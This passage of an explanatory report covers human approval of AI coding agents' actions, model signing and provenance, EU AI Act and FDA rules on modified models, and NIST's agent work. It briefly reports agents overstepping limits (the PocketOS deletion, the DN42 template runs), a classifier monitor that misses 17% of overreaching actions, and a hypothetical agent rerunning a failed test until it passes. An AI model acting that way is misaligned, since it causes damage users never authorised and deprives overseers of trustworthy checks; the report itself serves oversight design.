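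Approval can also become a habit. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but a person who almost always clicks "yes" has little reason to read closely. Anthropic also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

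### Which changes can skip approval

The main argument for removing some approvals is that reviewers have limited attention. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests a day, 36 of which affect only a disposable test environment. A reviewer with two hours a day can spend three minutes on each request, or skip the test requests and spend half an hour on each of the four that affect production. Anthropic says that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses it can reach, reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use.

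The argument for keeping approval is that a change may look safer than it is. The PocketOS agent apparently treated what it was deleting as part of the test environment. Reversing a change may not undo its effects. An operator can close a public port after an hour, but can't take back what outsiders read in the meantime. Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, as when the DN42 agent repeatedly applied the same template.

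Another model can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic built a classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's test, it missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted. That miss rate is too high for the classifier to be the only protection for a production database, but the classifier may still be better than a person who approves nearly everything.

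Skipping approval seems reasonable when the account itself limits the damage an agent can do, for example a test account with a GPU quota and no real data or production credentials. The agent's own judgment that a step is low-risk isn't enough. A person should still approve deletions in production, public access, higher spending limits and any replacement of the model file.

### What signatures and build records prove

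If a fault reaches production, the operator needs to know which model was running and who changed it. A digital signature helps identify the model. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool that calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, for each file in a model and signs the list of hashes. If someone later changes even one weight, the file's hash no longer matches and verification fails.

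A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since someone with a particular key or account signed them. It doesn't prove that the model is safe or accurate, that the signer had good intentions, or that the signer's account was secure. If Hugging Face's conversion bot had signed its files and an attacker had stolen its token, the attacker might have been able to publish altered models with valid signatures.

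Conversion produces new files, which the original signature doesn't cover. Whoever converts the model has to sign the new files and record how they made them. Such a record is called provenance, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for it. SLSA's first build level requires a provenance record. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. The third also requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the build's own commands.

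The third level matters most for agents, because even an agent that controls the conversion commands can't forge the record. For a quantized model, the record should include the hashes of the original model and the calibration data, the converter's version and settings, and the target hardware. The calibration data is needed to fully explain the converted model, because changing that data alone can change the model's answers. A conversion can still be bad even if its record is complete and accurate.

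A bill of materials lists what a deployment contains, including the model, its datasets and the software libraries. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for machine-learning models. When CERT/CC published six flaws in SGLang, an operator with such lists could have searched them to find every affected endpoint. A program should build the list from the installed files, since an agent writing it from memory might name the wrong version.

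Logs connect each change to the people and agents behind it. A useful entry includes the agent and its model version, the person who made the request, the person who approved it, the result and the hash of the plan. The agent needs its own identity, because if it uses an engineer's login, the log will attribute its actions to the engineer. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

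### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Changing a model's hardware, precision or inference engine can also create legal duties. The EU AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Among other requirements, these systems must be accurate and robust, and must have risk management, technical documentation and human oversight.

Those rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality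 management, had come out. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the delay doesn't suspend duties that already apply, such as those for general-purpose models.

Once the high-risk rules apply, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" will count as new and need another conformity assessment, the check it has to pass before release. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, explains that a change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or alters its intended purpose. Under EU product guidance, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests of unaffected parts.

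Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. An agent can't be a provider, because the Act assigns that role to people and organizations. A retailer whose agent quantizes a purchased hiring system could therefore become its provider, even if nobody at the company realized the agent had changed it.

The definition doesn't mention hardware, precision or engines, so the effect of the change is what counts. CERRE suggests that regulators look at whether a change creates new risks or significantly affects performance, bias or robustness. By those criteria, Rane's strict 32-bit conversions would probably be routine updates, while the 8-bit EfficientNet that lost most of its accuracy would clearly not be. The 8-bit ResNet-50 is harder to judge, because some of its answers changed although its accuracy barely did. In a hiring system, the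 judgment might depend on which applicants the changed answers affected.

CERRE does not settle a similar case, in which a company uses the vendor's own settings page to change how a hiring system weighs candidates and lower the cutoff for the shortlist. The system's risks may change even though its code and training data stay the same. In another example, a hospital system that scores patients' risk before surgery gets an update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The update itself is probably not a substantial modification, but it slightly changes what the scores mean, so a separate alarm system that relies on them may get worse. Quantization could cause the same problem by shifting a model's scores, as in the fraud-detector example.

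As of June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as a substantial modification. Until they appear, a provider can reduce the uncertainty by describing in the initial assessment the conversions it plans and the limits they must stay within. The CERRE paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which could benefit from a narrow definition, although according to the paper the views are the author's own.

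For general-purpose models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a different test, under which a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Ordinary quantization uses far less than that. But a company that turns a general-purpose model into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it doesn't change the model. CERRE notes that this rule fits poorly when an agent moves into a high-risk use on its own, and that it is unclear whether the agent's provider or its operator would then be responsible.

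### Changes to US medical devices

US rules for medical devices are more specific. If a device reached the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any software change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Guidance issued in 2017 by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how the agency interprets the rules. The guidance isn't binding, but it specifically mentions changes of libraries and hardware.

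| Change | EU high-risk system | US device with a 510(k) |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware | Counts if unplanned and compliance is affected | An "architecture" change, assessed case by case |
| New inference engine | Same test | Closest to an "infrastructure" change, such as a new compiler or library, assessed case by case |
| Lower precision | Same test, but more likely to count because answers can change | Depends mainly on the effect on clinical performance |

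Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if its risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if every test passes. It also has to compare each new version with the one the FDA cleared, not just with the previous one. If an agent made five conversions in a row and each changed 1% of the answers, the final version could differ from the cleared one on up to 5% of them. The manufacturer has to document every change, including those that don't need a new submission.

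A manufacturer can also get approval for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changes that follow such a plan don't need a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 version of this guidance gives different compatible hardware and updated cloud infrastructure as examples of changes a plan might cover.

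The plan must state whether software makes the changes automatically or a person takes part. The agency is willing to consider automatic changes and suggests setting clear limits on them. The manufacturer must also define in advance what counts as passing. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. An agent that repeated a failed test until it passed, without finding such a cause, would break this rule.

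The FDA says that departing from an authorized plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. The manufacturer is responsible for following the plan, whether an engineer or an agent makes the change.

### NIST's work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agents too, but its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ExecutiveGov lists the aims of NIST's agent initiative as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. In early 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST was gathering evidence from finance, health care and education about the problems of using agents in production. It also published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get authorization. Standards for identity and authorization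 could make it easier to trace a change to the agent that made it and the person who allowed it, but they wouldn't specify when a converted model needs new tests.
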